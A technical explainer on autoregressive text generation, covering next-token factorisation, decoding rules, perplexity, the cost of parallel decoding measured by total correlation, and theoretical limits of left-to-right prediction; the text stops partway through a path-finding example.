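# Autoregressive Generation in Language Models: Why Each Prediction Depends on Earlier Outputs

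## What is autoregressive generation?

Autoregressive generation is how most large language models write text. The model predicts one word or piece of a word, a program adds it to the text so far, and the lengthened text becomes the input for the next prediction. The name comes from statistics, where an autoregressive process predicts each value in a series from the values before it. In a language model, every prediction after the first depends on the model's own earlier output. This dependence helps keep a long answer coherent, but it also makes generation slow and keeps an early bad choice in the input for every later prediction.

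### Tokens, prefixes and the chain rule

A token is the unit of text that a model reads and writes: a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Each model has a fixed list of tokens, called its vocabulary. Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) reports a vocabulary of 262,000 tokens for one recent model. The prefix is all the text before the next token, including the user's prompt and whatever the model has written so far. For any prefix, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and these probabilities add up to 1. This distribution is called the next-token conditional. For example, p(sat | The cat) is the probability that the next token after "The cat" is "sat".

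A model that only ever predicts one token can still define a probability for a whole sentence, thanks to the chain rule of probability. For two tokens, the definition of conditional probability gives p(x1, x2) = p(x1) · p(x2 | x1). Repeating the step covers a sequence of any length n:

p(x1, ..., xn) = p(x1) · p(x2 | x1) · ... · p(xn | x1, ..., xn-1)

Writing the probability of a sequence as a product like this is called factorisation. It is exact for any distribution over sequences, whether of English sentences or random digits, so it doesn't depend on any assumptions about how language works.

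The chain rule alone doesn't reduce the number of parameters a model needs. Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues (2003) calculated in *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* that a complete probability table for ten consecutive words from a vocabulary of 100,000 would have 10^50 − 1 free parameters. Splitting the table into ten conditionals leaves that count unchanged, because the tenth factor needs a separate distribution for each of 10^45 possible prefixes. Nobody could store such a table or find enough text to fill it. In practice, a neural network with vastly fewer parameters estimates each factor, which introduces approximation. Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Decoding as a Martingale*, likewise describe language models as learned approximations to the next-token conditional. A bad sentence can therefore come from a poor estimate of a factor or a poor method of picking tokens,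 but not from the chain rule itself.

### The generation loop

Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues (2024), in their university lecture notes *Text Generation*, describe the procedure as a short loop that starts with some initial text, then repeatedly picks the next token using the model's distribution and appends it to the text.

First comes a forward pass, one run of the network from input to output. The network takes in the prefix and computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. Scores can be any real numbers, so a function called softmax turns them into probabilities. If token i has score s_i, then

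p_i = exp(s_i) / (exp(s_1) + exp(s_2) + ... + exp(s_V))

where V is the size of the vocabulary. The exponential makes every value positive and the division makes them sum to 1. Only differences between scores matter. If two tokens are the only serious candidates and one scores 0.405 higher than the other, softmax gives them 0.6 and 0.4, since exp(0.405) is about 1.5.

A decoding rule then picks one token, and the program appends it to the prefix. The loop stops when the rule picks a special end token from the vocabulary or when the text reaches a set maximum length, so the length of an answer isn't fixed in advance.

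The model adds only the chosen token to its input for the next prediction. If the rule picks "sat" at a probability of 0.6, the next forward pass runs on "The cat sat" as if a person had typed it, and the 0.4 probability of the alternative has no further effect. Each pass needs the token from the previous one, so a 500-token answer takes 500 passes. Jin's (2026) doctoral thesis on faster generation, *Self-Orchestrating Language Models*, describes this as a chain in which every step depends on the output of the preceding one. Non-autoregressive decoding instead predicts many tokens in the same step, without conditioning them on one another.

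### Choosing a token

The same model can produce very different text under different decoding rules. Suppose that after "The cat" a model gives "sat" a probability of 0.6 and "ran" 0.4. After "The cat sat", the words "down" and "still" each have a probability of 0.5. After "The cat ran", "away" has 0.9 and "down" has 0.1. If the text always ends after the fourth word, the chain rule gives the probability of each complete continuation.

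| Continuation | Probability | Log-probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| sat down | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | −1.20 | 1.83 |
| sat still | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | −1.20 | 1.83 |
| ran away | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 | −1.02 | 1.67 |
| ran down | 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 | −3.22 | 5.00 |

Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at every step. Here it picks "sat", then either "down" or "still", which are equally likely, and either way the continuation has a probability of 0.30. It misses the most probable continuation, "ran away", which has a probability of 0.36, because "ran" is less likely than "sat" as the first word. In *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of decoding methods, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) identify this as the main drawback of greedy decoding, but add that the method is still widely used.

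Beam search keeps several partial sequences at once. With a beam of two, the program keeps both "sat" and "ran", extends each, compares the probabilities of the resulting sequences and ends with "ran away". It may still miss the most probable sequence, which can begin with a token that fell outside the beam. According to Wang and colleagues, beam search works well for translation and summarisation, where the length of the output is fairly predictable, and less well for dialogue or stories. It also tends to produce repetitive text. People do not always choose the most likely word when they write, and text that maximises probability tends to be flat.

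Sampling draws the next token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. Over many runs of the example, "ran away" would turn up 36% of the time and "ran down" 4%, as in the table. In any autoregressive model, drawing each token in turn from its conditional distribution is equivalent to drawing a whole sequence from the model's distribution over sequences. Zhu and colleagues proved a related result about the gap, at each step, between the token drawn and the probabilities the model gave. For "sat", the gap is +0.4 when the word is drawn, which happens 60% of the time, and −0.6 otherwise, so it averages to zero. The average is also zero at every later step, whatever the model has written so far, so the running total of the gaps does not tend to rise or fall. The proof concerns the model's own probabilities, not whether they match real language.

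Most systems adjust the distribution before sampling from it. The most common adjustment is temperature, a number t that divides every score before the softmax. Values below 1 sharpen the distribution, values above 1 flatten it, and as t approaches 0, sampling turns into greedy choice. At t = 0.5 the probability of "sat" rises from 0.60 to 0.69, and at t = 2 it falls to 0.55. Because temperature acts on one step at a time, a low temperature favours the most likely next token but can make the most likely sequence less probable. For example, lowering t to 0.5 cuts the probability of "ran away", the most likely sequence, from 0.36 to 0.30 and raises "sat down" and "sat still" to about 0.35 each.

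Other rules exclude unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. Wang and colleagues point out that a fixed k throws away good candidates when the distribution is flat and lets in poor ones when it is peaked. Top-p sampling instead keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.9, it would keep both "down" and "still" after "sat", but only "away" after "ran".

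### Log-probability and perplexity

The probability of a long text is a product of many numbers below 1, and it soon becomes too small for a computer to store. Programs therefore add the logarithms of the probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities themselves. The log-probability of "ran away" is ln 0.4 + ln 0.9, or about −1.02, against −1.20 for "sat down". Taking logarithms doesn't change how the texts rank, and values closer to zero mean more probable text.

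Longer texts have lower log-probabilities because they have more factors, so a fair comparison needs an average per token. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model gives a probability to each target token, such as "chocolate" after "I really like", and the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities is the log-perplexity, also known as the cross-entropy loss. Its exponential is the perplexity. For "ran away", the average is 0.51 and the perplexity is 1.67. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as it would be between two equally likely tokens. The lowest possible value is 1, for a model that gives every correct token a probability of 1.

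Researchers normally compute perplexity on human-written text that was not in the training data. The prefix at each step is the real text, as it is in training with teacher forcing. The score therefore measures the quality of the estimated factors, not the effects of a model conditioning on its own output.

Within those limits, perplexity is a useful gauge of progress. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed it as a common yardstick for AI developers and published figures for models from OpenAI, where Pachocki is chief scientist. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5 and were measured on a fixed set of OpenAI's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted a trend to them in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluator METR. They found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen at a rate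 of about 0.156 a year since February 2026, which means the annual decline in perplexity went from roughly 2% to roughly 14%.

Perplexity is harder to compare between different families of models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that scores shift with the dataset and with the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, and that OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mowshowitz also observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little in perplexity, and attributes most of OpenAI's progress in that period to later stages of training and the shift to reasoning models, which base-model perplexity does not capture.

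### From Shannon's guessing game to GPT

Judging a predictor by how well it guesses the next symbol is an older idea than neural language models. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon, the founder of information theory, asked a subject to guess an unfamiliar passage one letter at a time while seeing the correct text up to that point. In one run the subject guessed 89 of 129 letters correctly, and the mistakes came mostly at the beginnings of words and syllables, where more continuations were possible. In another test, where the subject knew the 100 preceding letters, the first guess was right 80 times out of 100.

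From such results Shannon estimated that ordinary literary English carries about one bit of information per letter, given long stretches of context. If all 26 letters and the space were equally likely, the figure would be 4.76 bits. One bit per letter corresponds to a perplexity of 2. Shannon also noticed that an identical twin of the guesser could recover a passage in which dashes replaced every correctly guessed letter, because the twin would make the same guesses. A good predictor is therefore also a good compressor, and Pachocki still describes the core of modern AI as training a compressor on a very large body of data.

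For decades the practical models were n-grams, which estimate the probability of the next word from counts, using only the last few words, usually two, instead of the full prefix. They also treat "cat" and "dog" as unrelated symbols. Bengio and colleagues replaced the counts with a neural network that learned a feature vector, a list of numbers, for each word. Words with similar roles end up with similar vectors, so a training sentence about a cat walking in a bedroom also raises the probability of a dog running in a room. Their largest model used five words of context and a vocabulary of 17,964 words. By their formula it had about 12 million parameters, while a full table for six-word sequences would need about 3 × 10^25.

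The network outperformed the best n-gram models, but by uneven margins. On the Brown corpus, about 1.2 million words of varied English, it reached a test perplexity of 252, against 312 for the best n-gram model. On a larger set of Associated Press news, it reached 109 against 117, after about three weeks of training on 40 processors. Both of the network's results came from averaging its predictions with those of a three-word n-gram model, which lowered the perplexity. These perplexities are measured per word over a small vocabulary, so they can't be compared with today's token-based figures.

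GPT models keep that network's output stage, which scores every word and then applies a softmax. They differ in the network before it, the length of the prefix and the amount of data. Their network design, the Transformer, can compute predictions for all positions of a training text in parallel, though generation still runs one token at a time. *Continuous diffusion language models* (Dieleman, 2026) calls this recipe extremely scalable and traces its development through GPT-2 and GPT-3 to the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. By then, language models had also overtaken people at Shannon's game, according to *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022).

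Autoregressive generation remains the norm. Dieleman, a Google DeepMind researcher who has worked on the rival diffusion approach, wrote in August 2026 that modern language models are by and large autoregressive. In a report introducing a model that generates text another way, Google DeepMind also describes autoregressive models as dominant.

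## Why must each prediction depend on the tokens already chosen?

A text can usually continue in several acceptable ways, but its words must all belong to the same continuation. Autoregressive generation keeps them consistent by basing each prediction on the tokens already chosen, which rule out some continuations and leave the rest open. A program that chooses several words independently can write nonsense even if its probabilities for each word are correct.

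### Choosing two words separately

Suppose the next two words of a text should be either "New York" or "Los Angeles", each with a probability of 0.5. *How Much Dependency Can a Marginal Rule See?* (Asadov, Kayumov and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to explain what parallel generation loses. An autoregressive model first gives "New" and "Los" a probability of 0.5 each, and the program draws one. The next forward pass has that word in its prefix, so the model gives a probability of 1 to "York" after "New" and to "Angeles" after "Los".

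Now suppose the model predicts both words in one step. At the first position, the right probabilities are 0.5 for "New" and 0.5 for "Los". At the second, they are 0.5 for "York" and 0.5 for "Angeles". These are marginal distributions, meaning the probabilities at one position regardless of the words at other positions. The program draws a word from each distribution independently.

| Output | One word after the other | Both words separately |
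|---|---|---|
| New York | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Los Angeles | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| New Angeles | 0 | 0.25 |
| Los York | 0 | 0.25 |

Half the time the output is "New Angeles" or "Los York". More training wouldn't help, because both marginal distributions are already exact.

Taking the most probable word at each position separately can fail too. In the earlier example about the cat, the most likely first word is "sat", at 0.6. The most likely second word, averaged over both first words, is "away", at 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, compared with 0.34 for "down". Together these give "sat away", which has zero probability under the model's distribution.

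### Total correlation

Total correlation measures how strongly a group of words depend on one another. It builds on entropy, the measure of uncertainty behind Shannon's estimate of one bit per letter. For a choice with probabilities p1, p2 and so on,

H = −(p1 · log2 p1 + p2 · log2 p2 + ...)

A certain outcome has an entropy of 0, and an even choice between two options has an entropy of 1 bit. Total correlation is the sum of the separate entropies minus the entropy of the whole sequence:

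TC = H(y1) + ... + H(yn) − H(y1, ..., yn)

In the two-city example, each word on its own is an even choice, so the separate entropies add up to 2 bits. The pair is a single even choice between two cities, so its entropy is 1 bit. The total correlation is 2 − 1 = 1 bit. Total correlation is zero only when the words are independent.

The same number measures the error from choosing the words separately, as given by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the usual measure of how far one distribution lies from another. Here the divergence is the average, over the correct texts, of the base-2 logarithm of each text's true probability divided by its probability under separate draws. Each city has a true probability of 0.5 and a probability of 0.25 under separate draws, so the ratio is 2, its logarithm is 1, and the divergence is 1 bit. In general, the divergence for separate draws from the exact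 marginals equals the total correlation.

The chain rule shows where the bits go. The entropy of the whole sequence is H(y1) + H(y2 | y1) + ..., where each term is the uncertainty that remains about a token once the earlier ones are known. Subtracting this from the separate entropies gives

TC = [H(y2) − H(y2 | y1)] + [H(y3) − H(y3 | y1, y2)] + ...

Each bracket is the amount by which the earlier tokens reduce the uncertainty about one token. With the two cities, the uncertainty about the second word drops from 1 bit to 0 once the first word is chosen. In the cat example, it starts at 1.58 bits and falls to 1 bit after "sat" or 0.47 bits after "ran". Weighted by how often each word occurs, the average drop is 0.79 bits. An unusual word can occasionally make a later token harder to predict, but on average an earlier token never does.

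The marginal distributions alone do not determine how large the loss is. Asadov and colleagues compare four independent fair coins with four coins that must show exactly two heads in total. Each coin lands heads half the time in both cases, but the total correlation is 0 for the independent coins and 4 − log2 6, or about 1.4 bits, for the constrained ones. The marginals do set an upper limit, equal to the sum of the separate entropies minus the largest one. If only one position in a group is still uncertain, this limit is zero, and a program can fill in the whole group at once without loss.

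### Translating a sentence in one pass

Researchers met the problem in practice when they tried to speed up machine translation. An ordinary translation model reads a source sentence X and writes the translation one token at a time. Gu, Bradbury and colleagues (2017), in *Non-Autoregressive Neural Machine Translation*, built a Transformer that outputs all the words in a single pass. Its simplest form keeps the source sentence in every factor but leaves out the earlier output tokens:

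p(y1, ..., yT | X) = p(T | X) · p(y1 | X) · ... · p(yT | X)

Here T is the length of the translation. A one-pass model has no end token to mark the stopping point, so it needs the number of positions before it can fill any of them.

Translation is a fairly easy case for a model that chooses each word separately, because the source sentence determines most of the content, but correct translations still differ in wording. "Thank you." can become "Danke.", "Danke schön." or "Vielen Dank." in German, and a training corpus may contain all three. A model that gives some probability to each and chooses the words separately will also produce "Danke Dank." and "Vielen schön." Gu and colleagues named this the multimodality problem, because each acceptable translation is a mode of the distribution. They compared such a model to a panel of translators who each supply one word without knowing what the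 others have chosen.

Their solution was to have the model plan the translation before writing any words. The plan gives each source word a fertility, a term from older statistical translation for the number of output words that correspond to it. For "Thank you." and "Danke schön.", the fertilities are 2, 0 and 1, because both German words correspond to "Thank", none corresponds to "you", and the full stop matches the full stop. A small classifier, trained on the output of a separate word-alignment program, predicts the fertilities, which add up to the length of the translation. The part of the network that writes the translation then receives each source word repeated as many times as its fertility, here "Thank Thank .", so that every output position depends on the same plan.

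The plan still allows mixtures, since "Vielen Dank." has the same fertilities as "Danke schön." Gu and colleagues therefore also changed the training data, using a technique called sequence-level knowledge distillation. They trained an ordinary autoregressive model, the teacher, on human translations. They then had it translate every source sentence in the corpus and trained the one-pass model, the student, on the teacher's translations.

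The table gives their main results in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on how many word sequences a translation shares with human reference translations. All the one-pass models in it were trained further using the teacher's word probabilities. In two rows, the program also draws 10 or 100 fertility plans, produces a translation from each, and keeps the one to which the teacher gives the highest probability. The teacher can score a finished translation quickly because all the words are already there, so it can process every position in parallel.

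| System | English–German (WMT14) | English–Romanian (WMT16) | English–German (IWSLT16) | Time per sentence (IWSLT16) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 17.69 | 27.29 | 26.52 | 39 ms | 15.6× |
| One pass, best of 10 plans | 18.66 | 29.02 | 27.44 | 79 ms | 7.7× |
| One pass, best of 100 plans | 19.17 | 29.79 | 28.16 | 257 ms | 2.4× |
| Autoregressive, greedy | 22.71 | 31.35 | 28.89 | 408 ms | 1.5× |
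| Autoregressive, beam of 4 | 23.45 | 31.91 | 29.70 | 607 ms | 1× |

The fastest version was more than ten times as quick as greedy autoregressive decoding, and its time barely rose with sentence length. However, it scored three to six points below beam search. Many of its errors were repeated words. For a sentence about buying and selling wheelchairs, the German output contained "Stühle Stühle" ("chairs chairs"). The model had predicted the same word at two neighbouring positions, and neither prediction could depend on the other.

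In tests of each remedy on the smaller IWSLT dataset, distilled training data added about five BLEU points. Copying source words according to their fertilities, instead of spreading them evenly over the output, added two to four.

### How much the missing dependence costs

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2022), in *On the Learning of Non-Autoregressive Transformers*, proved that no one-pass model of the simple kind can come closer to its training data than the total correlation of that data. The proof is short. The divergence between the data and the model is

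KL = −H(y1, ..., yT | X) − (average of log p(y1 | X)) − ... − (average of log p(yT | X))

with the averages taken over the data. The negative average for each word is at least as large as that word's true entropy, H(yi | X), because no prediction beats the true distribution on average. Replacing each term with that minimum leaves the sum of the separate entropies minus the joint entropy, which is the total correlation given the source sentence. A perfect one-pass model reaches this floor and cannot go below it, whatever its size or parameters. An autoregressive model has no such floor and can, in principle, reach zero.

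They then estimated the total correlation of four translation datasets and trained both kinds of model on each, without distillation. Two were standard benchmarks, and two were synthetic datasets designed to have low dependence between output words.

| Dataset | Total correlation (bits) | Autoregressive BLEU | One-pass BLEU | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German (WMT14) | 2.50 | 27.11 | 11.79 | 15.32 |
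| English–Romanian (WMT16) | 2.20 | 33.70 | 23.72 | 9.98 |
| Synthetic B | 1.51 | 20.97 | 15.31 | 5.66 |
| Synthetic A | 0.92 | 26.96 | 26.61 | 0.35 |

The gap shrinks as the total correlation falls, and it almost disappears in the last row. There are only four datasets, and BLEU gaps on different datasets are not strictly comparable. The total correlations are also estimates from trained models, because nobody knows the true distribution of translations. Still, the pattern matches the theorem's prediction, and the small gap in the last row would be hard to explain if one-pass networks were simply weaker in general.

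The same work explains why, among these models, those with better translations often have much worse perplexity. In the two-city example, a model that gives "New" and "York" a probability of 0.9 each writes a real city 82% of the time ("New York" at 0.81 and "Los Angeles" at 0.01), compared with 50% for exact marginals. But its divergence from the true distribution rises from 1 bit to about 2.5, because it gives "Los Angeles" so little probability. Huang and colleagues saw the same pattern in real translation. A one-pass model trained with distilled data and a special masking scheme translated better than one trained to fit the human data directly, although its perplexity was about ten times as high.

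### Why another model's translations make better training data

Distillation helps because the teacher is consistent, even though its translations are on the whole worse than the human ones. Human translators render "Thank you." in several ways, while a teacher that decodes greedily picks the same one every time. If the training data contain only "Vielen Dank.", then "Vielen" is certain at the first position and "Dank" at the second, so the model has no alternative translations to mix up.

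Zhou, Gu and Neubig (2019), in *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Non-autoregressive Machine Translation*, tested this explanation with a corpus in which the modes were easy to see. They paired English sentences from the proceedings of the European Parliament with their German, French and Spanish translations. Nothing in the input indicated which language to write. An autoregressive model trained on this mixture usually kept to one language for a whole sentence, since the first few words it wrote determined the language of the rest. A one-pass model mixed the languages within a sentence. When Zhou and colleagues kept just one randomly chosen translation for each English sentence, the one-pass model mixed them less. It mixed them even less when it learned from the autoregressive model's output, probably because that model's choice of language, unlike a random choice, followed some pattern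 in the sentence.

They also devised a measure of complexity, the average uncertainty about the translation of a source word. It was 3.67 for the full three-language corpus, 3.30 after the random selection and 2.64 after distillation. The last figure is lower than the 2.81 for English–Spanish alone, the simplest of the three language pairs.

Another experiment kept the teacher fixed and changed only how it chose its words. The students were plain one-pass models, tested on English–German translation.

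| How the teacher chose words | Complexity of the data | Student's BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 3.62 | 6.6 |
| Sampling from the top 10 | 2.41 | 14.6 |
| Greedy | 1.96 | 18.9 |
| Beam search | 1.90 | 19.5 |

Sampled translations keep the variety in the teacher's distribution, and a student trained on them did worse than the 11.4 that the same kind of model reached on human data. Since replacing human text with machine text did not help by itself, the benefit of distillation comes from narrowing the choice of translations.

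A drawback of narrowing is that the distilled translations followed the source's word order more closely than human translations did, so a student has less chance to learn freer constructions. The best amount of simplification depended on the student. The plain one-pass model did best with data from a small teacher, whose output was simpler, while a stronger model that edits its output over several passes did best with data from the largest teacher.

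Distillation cut the one-pass model's divergence from its training data from 4.41 to 2.42, by Huang and colleagues' measure, and raised its BLEU score on English–German from 11.79 to 20.87. The distilled translations were closer, on average, to a set of ten additional human translations than the original human references were. People word translations very differently, and the teacher's versions tend to fall somewhere in the middle.

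Other methods reduce the ambiguity further. One, called GLAT, shows the model some of the correct words during training and hides more of them as the model improves. Huang and colleagues combined GLAT with a refined form of distillation and a choice among three candidate lengths. Their one-pass model scored 26.89 on English–German, against 27.11 for the autoregressive Transformer, and ran 14.6 times as fast. On Chinese–English it scored 24.42, against 23.89 for the Transformer. Earlier, *Latent-Variable Non-Autoregressive Neural Machine Translation with Deterministic Inference Using a Delta Posterior* (2019) reported a one-pass model, trained on distilled data, that beat its autoregressive baseline on a Japanese–English dataset and ran 8.6 times as fast.

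These results show that a good translation does not require each word to depend on the words before it during generation. Something still has to choose between the alternatives, and here the autoregressive teacher does much of that in advance, when it generates the training data. This suits translation, where one good answer per sentence is enough, better than open-ended writing, where a user may want many different answers to the same prompt.

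### Restoring the dependence over several passes

Another approach is to let the model look at its own draft. In *Mask-Predict*, Ghazvininejad, Levy and colleagues (2019) trained a Transformer to predict hidden words in a translation from the source sentence and the words still visible. They hid a random number of words during training, from one to all of them. The model can use context on both sides of a gap, whereas a left-to-right model sees only the prefix.

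To translate, the model first predicts the length of the translation and then predicts every word at once, as a one-pass model would. The program keeps the words with the highest probabilities, hides the others and runs the model to predict them again. The number of hidden words shrinks in equal steps. For a translation of N words and T passes, the program hides N · (T − t) / T words before pass t, counting from zero. With 12 words and three passes, it hides all 12, then 8, then 4.

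Ghazvininejad and colleagues illustrate this with a German sentence about French soldiers leaving. The first pass gave "The departure of the French combat completed completed on 20 November." The program kept "The", "20", "November" and the full stop. Given these tokens, the second pass produced "The departure of French combat troops was completed on 20 November." The third pass predicted four of the tokens again and changed three, replacing "departure" with the better word "withdrawal" and putting the date in a more usual form. Later passes can change words chosen earlier, which never happens in ordinary autoregressive generation.

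Repeated words, the typical sign of the multimodality problem, became rare within a few passes. These are the results for English–German:

| Passes | BLEU | Repeated tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.05 | 16.72% |
| 2 | 22.91 | 5.40% |
| 3 | 24.99 | 2.03% |
| 4 | 25.94 | 1.07% |
| 5 | 26.30 | 0.72% |

The second pass improved the translation the most, even though only a few words were fixed when it began. A few words are often enough to settle which translation the rest should follow, just as "New" settles that the next word is "York". After ten passes the score was 27.03, compared with 27.74 for an autoregressive Transformer of the same size. Across the four main tests, the gap was between 0.5 and 1.2 points.

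Distilled data also helped the same model less as the number of passes grew. With a single pass, it scored 10.64 after training on human translations and 18.05 after training on distilled ones, a difference of more than seven points. With four passes the difference was under four points, and with ten it was 2.4. That makes sense if both methods remove alternatives, distillation from the data before training and extra passes during generation.

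Words predicted in the same pass still cannot depend on one another. Huang and colleagues point out that their result applies to every pass, and that total correlation measures what each pass loses. Fixing one word at a time removes the loss but also the speed advantage. The tradeoff is clearest in long sentences. For translations of 40 tokens or more, BLEU was 25.0 with four passes, 27.5 with ten and 28.1 with one pass per token. For translations under ten tokens, BLEU was 21.8 with four passes and no higher than 22.4 with either ten passes or one per token.

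The gains in actual running time were modest. Mask-Predict was about three times as fast as autoregressive beam search with a loss of two BLEU points, and 30% faster at its best score of 27.03. The autoregressive baseline was hard to beat because it stored and reused earlier computations, which cut its time for the test set from 210 seconds to 128.5.

### Present methods with the same roots

One-pass translation models are now mostly of historical interest, but current systems still use their ideas. *A Survey on Parallel Text Generation* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) credits Mask-Predict with introducing to language the method of starting with a fully masked text and filling it in over several passes. The image generator MaskGIT uses a similar strategy, as do masked diffusion language models such as LLaDA and Dream. The training methods are also closely related. *BERT Is Already a Denoiser*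 (2026) describes a finding that the training loss of a masked diffusion model can be written as a mixture of ordinary losses for filling in hidden words.

Masked diffusion language models have the same problem. *Parallelism and Generation Order in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) restates the theorem for these models. Even with perfect predictions for each position, a parallel step loses the total correlation of the tokens it fills in. DiffusionGemma, a recent Google DeepMind model, begins from random tokens instead of masks but has the same limitation within each step.

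Asadov and colleagues estimated the size of this loss in four models from the LLaDA and Dream families, using encyclopedia articles and Python code. In three of the models, the loss averaged between 4.9 and 5.5 bits for four neighbouring tokens at the end of the visible text. A loss of 5 bits makes a typical continuation about 32 times less probable than it should be. When the models could also see the text after the gap, the average fell to about 1.7 bits, as expected if each known word removes some ambiguity. These figures are probably somewhat low, because a direct check on prose gave losses that were typically 0.4 to 1.1 bits larger. In the fourth model, an instruction-tuned version of Dream, the estimate was unreliable on prose.

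Work from the same period also contributed to methods that keep the left-to-right order. Blockwise parallel decoding, from 2018, predicts several future tokens at once and then checks them with the main model. Zhang and colleagues trace the multi-token prediction heads in recent language models back to this method.

Gu and colleagues' idea of a plan that all positions share also has a modern counterpart. In *Next-Concept Modeling*, Kumbong, Khare and colleagues (2026) train one network to encode a text as several layers of codes, from a short, coarse summary to a full-length, detailed version. A second network generates the layers in order, predicting all the codes within a layer in parallel. Each layer depends on the ones before it, so the dependent steps run from coarse to fine instead of from left to right.

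The tests used small models of roughly 100 million parameters. On German–English translation, the new model scored 22.6 BLEU with 11 passes, against 25.2 for an autoregressive model that took 64. It matched the autoregressive score when it generated many candidates and kept the one most similar to the rest, but that took 132 passes. With eight passes, it beat the autoregressive model on one-sentence summaries of news articles, scoring 28.0 against 24.4 on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with a human summary.

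## Does predicting left to right limit what a model can represent or learn?

Conditioning each token on the earlier ones keeps a text consistent, but the program must choose the start of an answer before the rest exists. That is awkward when the right start depends on the end, as in a detective story whose first chapter has to hide a clue. Predicting left to right could limit a model in three ways. The correct probabilities may take too long to compute, the network may do too little computation before each token, or training may fail to find weights that would solve the task.

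### Conditionals that are hard to compute

The chain rule factors a joint distribution exactly in any order, so left-to-right prediction does not rule out any distribution in principle. In practice, the conditional probabilities for one order may take far longer to compute than those for another.

Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021), in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, built an artificial language that shows this. Each string in it is a logical formula followed by a row of bits that makes the formula true. One of their examples is

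(A1 or not A2 or A3) and (A1 or not A4)

followed by 1101, which sets A1, A2 and A4 to true and A3 to false. Checking the whole string is easy, because A1 alone makes both brackets true. Predicting the first bit from the formula is harder. All the rows of bits that satisfy a formula are equally likely in this language, so the correct probability of a 1 is the share of satisfying rows that begin with 1. Here 11 of the 16 possible rows satisfy the formula and 8 of those begin with 1, which gives 8/11, or about 0.73. With 100 variables there would be about 10^30 rows to try.

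A shortcut is unlikely to exist, because it would also solve the satisfiability problem, the standard example of an NP-complete problem. Solutions to these problems are easy to check but, as far as anyone knows, hard to find. Take any formula F, renumber its variables to start from A2, and form the new formula "not A1, or F". The new formula always has a solution, since A1 can be false, but it has a solution with A1 true exactly when F has one. If a model gave the correct probability for the first bit, its answer would therefore show whether F has a solution.

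From this, Lin and colleagues proved that no ordinary autoregressive model can match the language at every length if its size and running time grow only polynomially with length. The proof uses the common assumption in complexity theory that programs of polynomial size cannot solve all NP-complete problems. Unlimited training data would not help, and a similar theorem covers models that only need to get each probability right to within a constant factor. These results concern the hardest formulas as length grows without bound. Lin and colleagues leave open whether most languages that are easy to check pose the same problem.

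The difficulty comes from having to write the formula before the bits that satisfy it. Someone producing such a string can avoid this by picking the bits first and then writing a formula they satisfy. A model can do the same if it may write hidden symbols before the visible text, and Lin and colleagues proved that this removes the limit. However, computing the probability of a visible string then requires adding up the probabilities of every hidden text that could have led to it. Hidden symbols help when the model writes both the formula and the solution, but finding a solution is still hard when a user supplies the formula in a prompt.

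Another option is to give up the factorisation and have a network score whole strings. Lin and colleagues tried this by multiplying an ordinary model's probability by a learned correction for the complete text. Perplexity improved slightly in every setting they tested, but drawing samples from such a model is much harder.

### How a chain of thought adds computation

Every forward pass runs the same number of layers, whether the next token is "the" or the answer to a long sum. A model can do more computation by writing out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, because each new token adds a forward pass that can use the results of earlier ones.

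A simple example is computing the parity of a bit string, which is 1 if the string has an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. For 101101, a model can write the parity so far after each bit: 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0. Each step needs only the previous result and one new bit, so a string of a thousand bits takes a thousand easy steps.

Computing parity without a chain of thought requires more precision. A transformer layer can average over all the bits, but among 1,000 bits, the averages for 500 and 501 ones are 0.500 and 0.501, and the two need opposite answers. A fixed number of layers can tell them apart with carefully chosen weights, but this is known to be extremely difficult for transformers to learn.

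*Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng et al., 2023) proves that there is a gap between answering directly and writing out the steps for other tasks, namely arithmetic expressions and systems of linear equations. Under a standard assumption, a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot answer these problems directly for inputs of every length unless its size grows faster than any polynomial in the input length. A transformer of constant size can solve them if it writes out the derivation.

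Merrill and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, related the gain to the number of intermediate tokens. If that number grows in proportion to the input, a transformer can do any task that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can do in one pass over the input. Such tasks include computing parity and tracking a ball under five cups through a long series of shuffles. With polynomially many tokens, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time. Unless P = NP, a chain of thought of that length would therefore still not be enough to decide whether any given logical formula can be satisfied.

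These theorems show that suitable weights exist. They don't show that training will find them.

### A path-finding task that next-token training fails

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed a task that is easy to solve and hard to learn in the usual way. The model reads a list of links between numbered points, in random order. The links form a star, with several branches of equal length running out from a central start. The model also reads the start and a goal, which is the end of one branch, and has to write the path between them. For example:

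- Links: 5→1, 7→3, 9→4, 1→8, 7→5, 3→9
- Start and goal: 7 and 8
- Answer: 7, 5, 1, 8

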